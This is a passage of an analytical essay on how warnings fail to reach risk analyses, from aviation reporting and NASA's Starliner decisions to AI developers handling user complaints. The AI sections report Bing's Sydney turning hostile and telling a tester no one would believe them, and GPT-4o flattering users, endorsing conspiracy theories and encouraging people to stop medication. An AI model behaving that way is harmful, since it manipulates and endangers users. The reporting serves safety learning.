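The labels must also stay with the entries when people copy and shorten them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that many shuttle hazard reports relied on words such as "believed", or on the fact that earlier flights had returned safely. It also reprinted Tufte's criticism of a slide from the engineers' briefing on the foam strike. In the slide's title, the engineers described the test data as indicating "conservatism". In the last line, they gave the size of the foam, which was so much larger than the pieces in the tests that the data provided hardly any evidence about the wing.

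## Which methods bring such knowledge into the analysis, and do they work?

Labelling an entry as a concern or as evidence helps only after somebody has made the entry. Engineers, regulators and psychologists have devised methods for the other points where knowledge of a hazard stops. Each method deals with one or two of the five steps. For example, protecting people who report a hazard doesn't prevent a manager from reading the report and waiving the rule. The published evidence for most of these methods consists of worked examples, and very few researchers have compared organizations that use a method with similar ones that don't.

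### Protecting people who report

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance to approach Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

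The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Since 1976 the programme has been run by NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report what went wrong. Experienced aviation staff read the reports, remove the names and alert whoever can fix the problem.

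People who report also get limited immunity. The FAA may still record that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally and has had no other violation in the past five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, and NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents without removing the names.

The operator at the imaginary petrol depot stays silent because he expects a complaint to do him more harm than good. If his report is anonymous and immunity protects him from a fine, he has a reason to file it even if he doubts that anyone will repair the switch. But immunity motivates only people who fear a penalty. An engineer who suspects a weakness in a design gains nothing from it because she has broken no rule.

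NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports in a busy year, which is good evidence that people will report if it is safe to do so. But the reports don't show how often each kind of mistake happens, because pilots choose what to send and favour the mistakes for which they might need protection. NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how common a problem is.

It is harder to tell whether the system has prevented accidents. Airline flying has become much safer since 1976, but many other things changed too. After the TWA crash, for instance, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. An alert about a confusing chart may well have saved an aircraft, but there is no way to count the crashes that alerts prevented. The best argument for the system is that it collects warnings like United's where other airlines can find them.

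### Searching records that already exist

Reporting systems don't help if analysts never look at the reports. The Dynamic Procedure for Atypical Scenarios Identification (DyPASI), which grew out of a European research project on emerging risks, makes searching them a fixed part of hazard identification. It targets the third step, at which reports should reach the analysts. The procedure has five stages, numbered 0 to 4, and Paltrinieri and colleagues applied some of these stages to a generic petrol storage tank.

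In stage 0 the analysts draw an ordinary bow-tie diagram. In stage 1 they decide what information they need, choose where to search, write a query and judge which results are relevant. For the depot, the researchers searched two accident databases, the British MHIDAS and the French ARIA, and two indexes of academic literature, Google Scholar and Scopus, using the terms "oil depot", "atmospheric storage", "tank", "gasoline" and "liquid".

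In stage 2 the analysts enter the results in a register and rank them by relevance and severity. The severity scale runs from near miss through mishap, incident and accident to disaster. All the records were about equally relevant to such a familiar type of tank, so the researchers ranked them mainly by severity.

| Kind of event | Records found | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Vapour cloud explosion | 10 | Disaster |
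| Natural event, such as an earthquake or flood | 6 | Disaster |
| Sabotage or attack | 6 | Accident |
| Fire, tank fire or other explosion | 30 | Incident |
| Rupture, leak, spill or overfilling | 27 | Mishap |

The ranking matters because vapour clouds make up only 10 of the 79 records, and a ranking by frequency would have put them well below fires and spills.

In stage 3 the analysts turn each new scenario into a chain of causes and consequences and add it to the bow-tie diagram, without repeating the whole study. In stage 4 they color each barrier on these branches green if it worked in a past event, orange if it failed at least once, and red if it is a new proposal. In a similar diagram for a fertilizer warehouse, the researchers marked training and inspections among the barriers that had failed before.

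The procedure is sensible, but its best-known demonstrations concern accidents whose causes investigators had already explained. Two of the nine "similar events" that the researchers list for Buncefield happened in 2009, four years after it. They also added a branch for petrol that breaks into droplets as it falls from an overfilled tank, which Paltrinieri and colleagues drew from past events that included Buncefield itself. An analyst in 2004 would have had less evidence to work from, and could not have searched Google Scholar or Scopus until November, when both opened.

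Even so, an analyst using the same search terms in 2004 could have identified the explosion hazard. The terms don't depend on hindsight, and both accident databases and published reports on most of the seven earlier incidents already existed. So DyPASI would probably have put a vapour cloud on Buncefield's list, though not the violence of the explosion. It would have been less likely to help at Toulouse, because the industry already knew of the four explosions that the researchers found and considered them out of date. An analyst who shared that view could have run the search, judged the results irrelevant in stage 2 and left the analysis unchanged.

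The researchers also applied the procedure to newer technologies, which is a fairer test because they did not know what would go wrong. For pipelines that carry captured carbon dioxide to underground storage, they found 39 American pipeline incidents between 1986 and 2008, and natural releases such as the one at Lake Nyos in Cameroon in 1986. They concluded that hazard studies could overlook a slow release of the gas, which is heavier than air and collects near the ground. In February 2020 a carbon dioxide pipeline burst near Satartia, Mississippi. The gas drifted into the village, and about 45 people went to hospital. The operator's model had not shown that a leak could reach the village. The case shows that old records can help identify an accident before it happens, but it is only modest support for DyPASI, because the burst was not a slow release and specialists already knew that carbon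 dioxide settles in low places.

Databases of past accidents also leave out much of what people know about a particular site. *Prevention of atypical accident scenarios* (Paltrinieri, Cozzani and colleagues, 2012) reports that Buncefield's supervisors disliked being unable to see from the pipeline's control system whether some lines were running or how fast. Searching those databases for "gasoline" and "tank" would not have found that complaint.

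Analysts therefore have to search the company's own files as well. In *There is no such thing as a black swan process incident*, Amyotte, Margeson and colleagues give the example of a pipe thinned by corrosion that failed at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in August 2012. A cloud of vapour engulfed 19 employees, who all escaped serious injury, and about 15,000 people in the area later sought medical treatment. An analyst would have had to look in four places to find all the warnings, which included earlier inspections at the same refinery, corrosion incidents at other Chevron refineries, a fire at a BP refinery and a bulletin from the federal Chemical Safety Board.

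The same paper recommends that companies survey their warning signs, analyze them as part of routine safety management and check the results at the next audit. It gives no evidence that companies that do this have fewer accidents. The claim that warning signs always precede accidents comes from looking back at accidents, so a company can't use it to decide which current warnings to act on.

### Getting doubts spoken and written down

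People in a hazard workshop tend to discuss what most of them already know, and someone who doubts a plan may not want to spoil the mood. In 2007 the psychologist Gary Klein described a remedy, the pre-mortem, in the Harvard Business Review. The leader tells the team to imagine that the plan has gone ahead and failed disastrously. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. Then they take turns reading out one reason at a time until the group has heard them all.

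Two features should help with the fourth step, at which the analysts record what people know. Everyone writes before anyone speaks, so one person's idea can't crowd out another's. The leader has also asked for reasons for failure, so someone who offers one doesn't look disloyal. In the sampling model, people mention a hazard they have thought of perhaps 30 percent of the time. Going round the table raises that to nearly 100 percent, but it doesn't bring out hazards that no one in the room thinks of.

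Klein wrote that imagining an event as already past improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30 percent, but the 1989 study he credited, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, doesn't support that claim. The study compared the explanations that people gave for events such as a new employee leaving a job. In the comparison retold in Chip and Dan Heath's book *Decisive*, people who imagined that the employee had already left gave 4.4 reasons on average, and people who considered whether it might happen gave 3.5. That is about 25 percent more reasons, but the employee was hypothetical, so nobody could check whether the reasons were correct. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington attributed the difference mainly to certainty about the outcome, and much less to placing it in the past.

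A later experiment, by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins in 2010, tested the pre-mortem itself by having 178 people evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other exercises did, such as listing its strengths and weaknesses. Lower confidence is useful if a team is overconfident, but it doesn't show that the team has found the hazard that matters. To test whether pre-mortems help find such hazards, researchers would have to compare hazard lists from workshops with and without a pre-mortem and see which included more of the accidents that followed.

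Doubts that people do voice can still disappear when somebody writes the safety case, because its purpose is to show that a system is safe. Some engineers therefore require the writers to include defeaters, which are recorded reasons to doubt a claim. The idea comes from philosophy, and engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute were among those who adapted it to safety cases. Suppose the depot's safety case claims that the high-level switch will stop the pump, because the switch passed all 20 of its tests. A defeater can attack the argument at any of three points:

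- The claim may be false. An operator saw the switch stick in January.
- The evidence may be unreliable. Someone copied the last five test results from the previous year's form.
- The evidence may be sound but not enough to support the claim. All 20 tests took place in summer.

The writers must answer each defeater, for example by testing the switch in the cold, or state that they accept the remaining doubt. A defeater of the third kind would have applied to the small-debris tests that NASA relied on in its analysis of the foam strike on Columbia.

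But a written doubt has no effect if people can sign the safety case without resolving it, as they did with the Nimrod's "Open" hazards. Defeaters need a rule that nobody may approve the case until someone has dealt with each one by name. The worked examples and practitioners' accounts in the literature on defeaters show that the method can expose gaps in an argument, but they don't compare its results with those of ordinary safety cases.

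Numbers can hide doubts too, as NASA's estimate of 99 percent for the foam staying on the tank did. In 2015 Aven argued for a new generation of risk assessment methods that give more weight to surprises. One of the tools he has promoted is a rating of the knowledge behind each probability. The analysts rate it as weak if any of these conditions holds, and as strong only if none does:

- The assumptions are strong simplifications.
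- Reliable and relevant data are scarce.
- Experts disagree.
- The analysts don't understand the process well, or have no model that predicts it accurately.

A manager would then see "99 percent, weak knowledge" and have a reason to ask why. The rating takes little time, and it would have suited H73, the Nimrod's poorly assessed fire hazard.

The rating is weak because analysts apply it to their own knowledge. Those at Toulouse relied on the industry's long record without a major explosion, and might honestly have rated their knowledge as strong. Aven's later versions add a question about whether anyone has searched for knowledge that others have and the analysts lack. Derbyshire and Aven go further and add a separate component to the assessment for "unknowledge", which is what the assessors do not presently know about an event, its triggers and its consequences. Analysts can't list everything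 they don't know, but leaving this component blank may prompt them to ask somebody else. These are proposals for how to present risk, and nobody seems to have tested whether managers who receive such ratings make better decisions.

### Giving objectors a route upwards

The fifth step fails when decision-makers hear a warning and overrule it, or when their subordinates overrule it for them. After the loss of Columbia, the accident board recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and all waivers of them, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA responded with a system it calls technical authority, in which specialists in engineering, safety and crew health work alongside each program but report to superiors outside it. The program does not control their funding. If a program manager wants to accept a risk to people's safety, these specialists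 must agree that the risk is acceptable, and the people who would be exposed to it must consent.

NASA also has a formal dissent process. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or file a dissent, which managers must escalate, as far as the head of NASA if necessary. The process would have given Rodney Rocha an approved way to raise the objection about Columbia that he wrote in an e-mail but never sent.

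The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar procedure, the differing professional opinion. An employee who thinks the agency has taken a wrong position on a technical matter can submit a written objection. A panel of three, including one member chosen from names the employee proposes, reviews it. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. In a related procedure called non-concurrence, an employee can decline to sign a document before it goes out and have the reasons filed with it.

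In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the first procedure to argue that the plant should not run until its owner had shown that the equipment could withstand shaking from newly discovered earthquake faults. The agency reviewed his case and rejected it in 2014. An outsider can't tell from the rejection whether the procedure failed or Peck was wrong. But Peck received a reasoned answer, and Leon Ray apparently never did when he warned about the shuttle's booster joint.

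Both organizations' procedures depend on someone being willing to disagree under their own name. People can no longer excuse their silence by saying there was no proper channel, but the procedures do less to reduce the fear of becoming known as a troublemaker.

### Starliner

A troubled spaceflight in 2024 tested NASA's reforms. Boeing's Starliner capsule launched on June 5, carrying the astronauts Barry Wilmore and Sunita Williams on a test flight that NASA planned to last eight to 14 days. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the International Space Station, and for a time it could not move forward. The capsule docked after four of the thrusters began working again.

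The weakness of Starliner's thrusters was an unknown known in the broad sense. The Space Review's *We failed them* summarizes an investigation that NASA published in February 2026. Thrusters had also failed on both uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. Even before the first flight, tests had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than the limits Boeing had qualified them for. Jared Isaacman, NASA's head, said that investigations of the earlier flights had often stopped short of the direct cause and either applied a fix or accepted the problem as unexplained. NASA then accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat question. Investigators concluded that this misrepresented how severe the danger was.

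While Boeing's Starliner capsule was docked, NASA and Boeing argued for weeks about whether the astronauts should return in it. The investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to engineers. Some felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Thiokol's engineers faced the same reversed burden of proof the night before Challenger's launch. Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026) quotes one person as saying, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed."

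The technical authorities, which NASA had made independent after the Columbia accident, also felt that the Starliner program undervalued or ignored their advice. The investigators wrote that it took "governance intervention" to get more data analysed before the final decision (quoted in Roberto, 2026, *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*). They also wrote that managers who seemed to have made up their minds before hearing everyone caused "organizational silence". Roberto, who had studied Columbia with colleagues, saw the same pattern in both cases.

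But this time NASA decided the other way. It tested thrusters on the ground, brought Starliner back empty in September 2024 and returned the astronauts in a SpaceX capsule the following March. During Starliner's return, another thruster failed in the part of the capsule that would have carried the crew. That left only one thruster to control movement in the same direction, and investigators judged that losing it would have killed anyone on board. The capsule landed safely, so the astronauts would probably have survived, but NASA was right to doubt that they would.

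The reforms deserve some credit, because people outside the program were able to force more analysis. But they had an advantage that the Columbia engineers lacked, because SpaceX could bring the astronauts home and NASA did not have to choose between using Starliner and leaving them in orbit indefinitely. Some of those interviewed thought that managers who had worked on the shuttle still assumed that a crew must return in the vehicle it came in. Without a second capsule, the objectors might have lost, and we can't tell from a single flight how much of the result was due to the reforms and how much to the alternative.

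NASA's independent safety panel commended the agency's handling of the mission in its report on 2024, according to Tribou's *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. At a meeting in December 2025, however, the panel argued that NASA had confused its decision-making by not declaring a mishap or a close call during the flight. One member, the former astronaut Charlie Precourt, said that declaring one soon after docking would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide. Both judgements can be right, since NASA reached a cautious decision through a poor process.

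The delay in declaring a mishap also affected what NASA could learn. Wattles (2026) reports in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'* that NASA at first let the Commercial Crew Program, which managed Starliner, investigate itself. NASA chartered an independent team in February 2025 and applied its most serious mishap label a year later. The team had recommended the label partly so that the event would enter NASA's mishap databases. The shuttle's foam strike of October 2002 had been left out of the formal record in much the same way. Technical authority does not prevent such omissions if the program under investigation can influence the label.

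The investigators traced the flight's problems to three organizational causes: NASA's hands-off approach early in the program, Boeing's weak systems engineering, and a culture of accepting more risk in order to have two companies able to carry astronauts. In the five years before the crewed flight, the program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. An independent specialist can object to a particular thruster but has little influence over this kind of pressure. Astronauts will not fly on Starliner again until 2028 because it needs further redesign, according to the Associated Press article *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

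### Measuring how much an analysis covers

None of these methods tells an organization how complete its analysis is. A simple measure would be

coverage = past incidents that the analysis already includes / past incidents on record

A similar method from the developers of DyPASI, Resilience based Early Warning Indicators (REWI), gives a site a set of figures to track, such as the number of safety audits in the last six months. One indicator for an oil depot is the fraction of past events, inside and outside the company, that the staff considered when they reviewed the safety report. The paper does not give a value for any real depot.

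Their 79 records for petrol tanks show how the measure behaves. Suppose a depot's analysis starts with only fires and spills, and the analysts then add the other kinds of event one at a time.

| The analysis includes | Records covered | Coverage | Records covered in the two "Disaster" groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires and spills | 57 of 79 | 72% | 0 of 16 |
| Also sabotage | 63 of 79 | 80% | 0 of 16 |
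| Also natural events | 69 of 79 | 87% | 6 of 16 |
| Also vapour clouds | 79 of 79 | 100% | 16 of 16 |

An analysis can cover 80 percent of the records and still miss everything in the groups that the researchers rated most severe, so the depot learns more by calculating coverage separately for each level of severity.

The score also depends on how generously someone counts an incident as covered. An entry that reads "fire or explosion" would cover almost everything but be of no use. A lenient scorer might also have counted the Buncefield accident as covered because the site's analysis included a vapour cloud at the loading gantry. An incident should count only if the analysis includes the same kind of event, at the same kind of equipment, with consequences about as bad as the real ones. Two people who did not write the analysis should score the list separately.

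A high score on past incidents can also be misleading, because analysts who build their list from the 79 records will necessarily cover all 79. The same problem affects a claim about REWI. Paltrinieri and colleagues added some of the indicators after comparing their first list with the causes of the Buncefield explosion, so a good match was to be expected. That match was their reason for concluding that the indicators would probably have prevented the explosion.

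The fair test is to freeze the analysis on a certain date and check whether it covers the incidents that happen afterwards. Covering all of the next 20 would be encouraging but not conclusive, because an analysis that misses 14 percent of incidents would still have about a 5 percent chance of covering all 20. A company with few incidents would have to use those of its whole industry.

Researchers could test DyPASI in this way now, using the safety reports of ordinary depots as they stood in 2015. One team would revise the reports with DyPASI and another in the usual way, both using only records that existed then. The researchers would score the two sets of reports against the incidents of the following ten years. The main difficulty would be finding analysts who did not remember those incidents.

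Coverage can reveal hazards that are missing from the analysis (the strict cases), but not hazards that analysts listed and managers then accepted, such as the shuttle's booster joint and falling foam. For those, a reviewer would need another measure, such as how many listed hazards have waivers and how long ago anyone last reviewed them.

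## Do AI users' reports reach the developers' risk analysis?

An organization needs a list of past incidents to calculate how much its risk analysis covers. For companies that develop general-purpose AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of the information for that list is scattered among users, who try things that nobody at the company has tried. Users can report trouble by pressing a "thumbs down" button, writing to the company or complaining on social media. Their complaints then have to reach the people who assess the model's risks, just as entries in the depot's shift log have to reach the people who revise the depot's risk analysis.

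### How developers identify hazards

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which explain how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Most rely on capability thresholds, meaning that the developer promises to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as being able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that the frameworks mention workshops with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of identifying hazards, but describe no systematic method.

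His list of methods doesn't include reports from users. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework draws on the company's own research and "signals", and on feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. It doesn't name users, although the signals could include their reports. The framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a complaint about one disturbing conversation falls outside it. Another team may still deal with the complaint.

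*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that capability thresholds use a model's abilities as a stand-in for risk. Many frameworks give less systematic attention to how people get access to a model and the setting in which they use it, which is mostly what users' reports are about.

Mylius recommends STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method used in aviation and other high-hazard industries. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. They then ask how each control action could be unsafe, for example because it comes too late. Mylius tried the method on an AI agent that does research inside a company and might leak its code. A diagram for a public chatbot could show whether any feedback goes from users to the people who can withdraw the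 model.

### Bing's test users

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on February 7, 2023. Within days, users found that it could turn hostile or declare its love for them. In one conversation, which the New York Times put on its front page, it told the columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney and that he was not happily married.

Deepa Gupta, a test user in India, had complained of similar behaviour on Microsoft's support forum on November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT (Willison, 2023, *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*). Gupta wrote that Sydney became rude when compared to a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot answered, "No one will listen to you or believe you." Mollman (2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*) could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they resembled the ones Roose received. Microsoft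 did confirm that it had been testing a precursor called Sydney in India since late 2020.

Another user wrote on the forum, in effect, that Microsoft should remove the bot or "fix it completely". *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that the customer service representative replied that she wasn't sure she understood the post, and asked whether it was about Bing. After the launch, the Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin claimed that the company had received "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

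The complaints were dated and posted on Microsoft's own website during a test meant partly to collect feedback, so the company's analysts could have seen them. Microsoft has not published its risk analysis for the chatbot, though its president, Brad Smith, said staff had studied the potential harms thoroughly. If Parakhin's account is right, the complaints stopped at the third step, between the support forum and the analysts.

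Microsoft can reply that these were a few posts about an earlier model, and nobody has published how many other complaints the testers made. Matsakis forgives the executives for missing the posts but not for being surprised, because Microsoft had withdrawn another chatbot, Tay, in 2016 after it posted racist messages. So it was already known that chatbots can become abusive, and the forum posts were evidence that this one did. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, may have been right that problems like those in Roose's conversation would be "impossible to discover in the lab", but Microsoft had been testing outside the lab for two years.

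Microsoft acted quickly once newspapers had reported the complaints. GeekWire quotes its explanation that trouble tended to arise in sessions of 15 or more questions, and that people were using the Bing chatbot for entertainment in a way the company "didn't fully envision". Microsoft then limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, as it announced in *The new Bing & Edge*. According to the same notice, about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages, so a test that samples ordinary conversations would contain very few that long.

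### Why Anthropic's tests missed what users noticed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the company knew of users' complaints and still took weeks to find the cause. The complaints were about poor answers rather than danger, but Anthropic published dates and proportions, which it says it doesn't usually do.

On August 5, 2025, a fault at Anthropic began sending about 0.8 percent of requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. On August 25 and 26 it introduced two more faults, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. On August 29, a routine change in how it distributed requests among servers made the first fault much worse, and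 in the worst hour, on August 31, that fault affected 16 percent of the model's requests. Anthropic had opened an investigation by then, and it corrected the faults during September.

Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The complaints were confusing because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, and many users noticed nothing wrong. The company's privacy rules also limit when engineers may look at conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so an engineer who read a complaint on social media often couldn't see the conversation behind it.

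A small calculation shows why such a fault can stay hidden. Suppose users have a million conversations a day and complain about one in 1,000, which makes about 1,000 complaints. Chance alone will typically move that number up or down by about 32, the square root of 1,000. Now a fault affects a fraction f of conversations, and people who encounter it complain five times as often as usual. The expected number of complaints is

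1,000 × (1 + 4f)

If f is 0.8 percent, the company receives 1,032 complaints, about as many as on an ordinary day. If f is 16 percent, it receives 1,640, an obvious increase.

Specific complaints would reveal the smaller fault too. If ten people a day normally complain about foreign characters in their answers and the fault adds 32 such complaints, the daily count rises from ten to 42. If those 32 complaints said only that the answers were bad, they would not stand out from the others. I invented these rates, and real complaint counts vary more than chance would predict, for instance after a new model appears.

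Dai, Raji and colleagues argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) that AI developers need a system for grouping users' complaints, because one person's bad experience seldom establishes that the AI is at fault. One system they draw on is VAERS, the American register of suspected vaccine side effects, whose staff look for effects reported unusually often after a particular vaccine. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination in individual patients, and researchers who analysed the register then found that the inflammation mainly affected younger men.

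Users' vague complaints in early August 2025 described a symptom but not the fault behind it, so the fault was probably not yet an unknown known. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the live system and to build better tools for investigating users' feedback while protecting their privacy.

### Psychological harm in long conversations

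People may not complain about a psychological harm because they don't recognize it. Someone may be delighted with a chatbot that has confirmed their delusions. The complaint then comes from a partner or relative, who usually doesn't have a record of the conversations.

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in a journal editorial whether chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. In the safety document it published for the model that August, OpenAI listed emotional reliance as a risk because some early testers had used language that suggested attachment, and it proposed further study.

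Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, looked for signs of the problem in 137,154 posts on ChatGPT's main Reddit forum. They tracked how often people posted about 86 themes, selected from 128 that a program had found in the text. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and about emotional attachment to it, began to increase almost immediately after GPT-4o appeared. A method the researchers designed for real-time monitoring could have detected the increase by October 2024.

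The study is weaker evidence of harm. Forum users are not typical of ChatGPT's users, and people post about what strikes them as new or moving, so more posts do not necessarily mean more use. Many people who turn to a chatbot for comfort may benefit from it. The researchers also knew in 2026 that emotional attachment had become a public issue. An analyst in October 2024 would have seen a rising theme among dozens of others and had to decide which deserved attention.

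OpenAI was measuring emotional use of ChatGPT by then or soon afterwards. In March 2025 it published studies with the MIT Media Lab, including an automated analysis of conversations and a four-week experiment with about 1,000 people. In late April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users complained that ChatGPT was flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week and said it would test future models for flattery before release.

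Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives or partners who had developed spiritual delusions in long conversations with ChatGPT. Some of these episodes had lasted weeks, so the April update could not explain them all. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that the flattery got a quicker response partly because examples were funny and easy to reproduce, and likes and reposts on Twitter showed how many people had noticed it. The Reddit accounts, by contrast, were individual stories. The researchers add that delusions are harder to fix, since OpenAI could not end them by withdrawing one update.

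They expected no public response from OpenAI on the delusions, but one came later in 2025. In August, when the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In October it estimated that in a given week, about 0.07 percent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI then claimed 800 million weekly users, so these shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused any of these crises, because people also have them without a chatbot. OpenAI already tested its models on suicide and self-harm, and it then added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for new models.

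Emotional reliance was an unknown known in the broad sense from August 2024, because OpenAI had written it down but for more than a year did not include it in its standard tests before a release. Delusions were closer to a strict case, at least in the spring of 2025, when families had described them publicly and OpenAI's published tests did not cover them. The public documents don't show how much OpenAI's staff already knew.

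### Letting software read the conversations

Developers have users' conversations, so they can look for problems without waiting for complaints. Anthropic built a system called Clio that groups large numbers of chats by similarity and has Claude describe each group. Staff can read the descriptions without reading anyone's chat, which reduces the privacy problem. The method also covers users who would never complain, such as someone who is happy with a delusion.

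But software that looks for rare harms raises many false alarms. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, the rate OpenAI estimated. A program that detects 90 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else will flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that they are hard to detect and measure. A developer that knows the error rate can still use the flags to estimate a trend, but they are a poor basis for deciding that a particular person is ill.

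Grouping chats also works best for common behavior. A harm that affects a few users in unusual ways may never form a group, and a delusion that grows over three weeks may look harmless in any single chat. Users' reports can supply the history that a single chat lacks. A person also has to decide whether a new group of conversations belongs in the risk analysis, because clustering programs don't do this.

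### What developers must do with a report

Some reporters are researchers who have found a flaw and want to tell everyone it affects. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a centre that would pass reports to all the developers concerned. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. The survey found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

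Their own tool, FLARE-AI, requires six answers and can send one report to several developers, security agencies and databases. It accepts reports of flaws that have not yet hurt anyone. That should help at the third step, though the researchers have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. The scheme does not require developers to act on the reports they receive.

Public incident databases impose no duty on developers either. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and the OECD's monitor collects news stories. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such databases probably over-represent events that attract attention, rather than the most likely or most severe ones. Developers can still search them with little effort for hazards missing from their risk analysis.

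The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. It sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days and counts serious harm to mental health as a serious incident. The code also lists user feedback among the ways to monitor a model after release, and calls for developers to use the monitoring results when they identify risks. The EU has postponed the Act's stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the first of these take effect in December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

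California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office. These include deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The public can report incidents too. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

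| Channel | What the developer must do with a report | Must it update its risk analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw disclosure | Nothing, beyond what its own programme promises | No |
| Public incident databases | Nothing | No |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Document and report serious incidents, with possible corrective measures | It must assess systemic risks, but the Act sets no specific trigger for a revision |
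| EU code of practice | Report serious incidents within two to 15 days | Yes, if an incident or near miss materially undermines its reasons for accepting a systemic risk |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Report and investigate serious incidents, and assess the risk | Yes, using data from monitoring after release |
| SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Large developers must review their framework yearly, and they choose what else triggers an update |

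Dai, Raji and colleagues give the example of someone who reports that for two weeks a chatbot has been telling their partner that they are a "chosen one". Suppose the partner stops taking medication and is hospitalized in Lyon. A developer that follows the EU code would have to report the case if it had good reason to suspect that its model was involved. It would have to revise its analysis only if it concluded that the case weakened its argument about a systemic risk (one that could affect society on a large scale). If the partner lived in Los Angeles, SB 53 would not require a report, because one person's breakdown is not a critical safety incident. A complaint made before the partner was hospitalized would give the developer the most time to act, but it would probably not count as a serious incident under the EU rules either.

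## Do concerns and incident records inside AI laboratories reach the risk analysis?

Unlike user complaints, staff concerns and logs of what a model did during training and testing start inside the company, where the people who assess the model's risks work. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic have described several cases from 2025 and 2026 in which such knowledge did not affect a decision. Most of the details come from the companies' own accounts, written after something had gone wrong.

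### The testers' unease about GPT-4o

Some of OpenAI's testers had misgivings about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released it anyway.

OpenAI checked the update in four ways. Automated tests measured its abilities and personality. Experienced staff talked with it at length, in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Safety tests, which could block a release, mainly measured whether the model would help malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of people using the old one.

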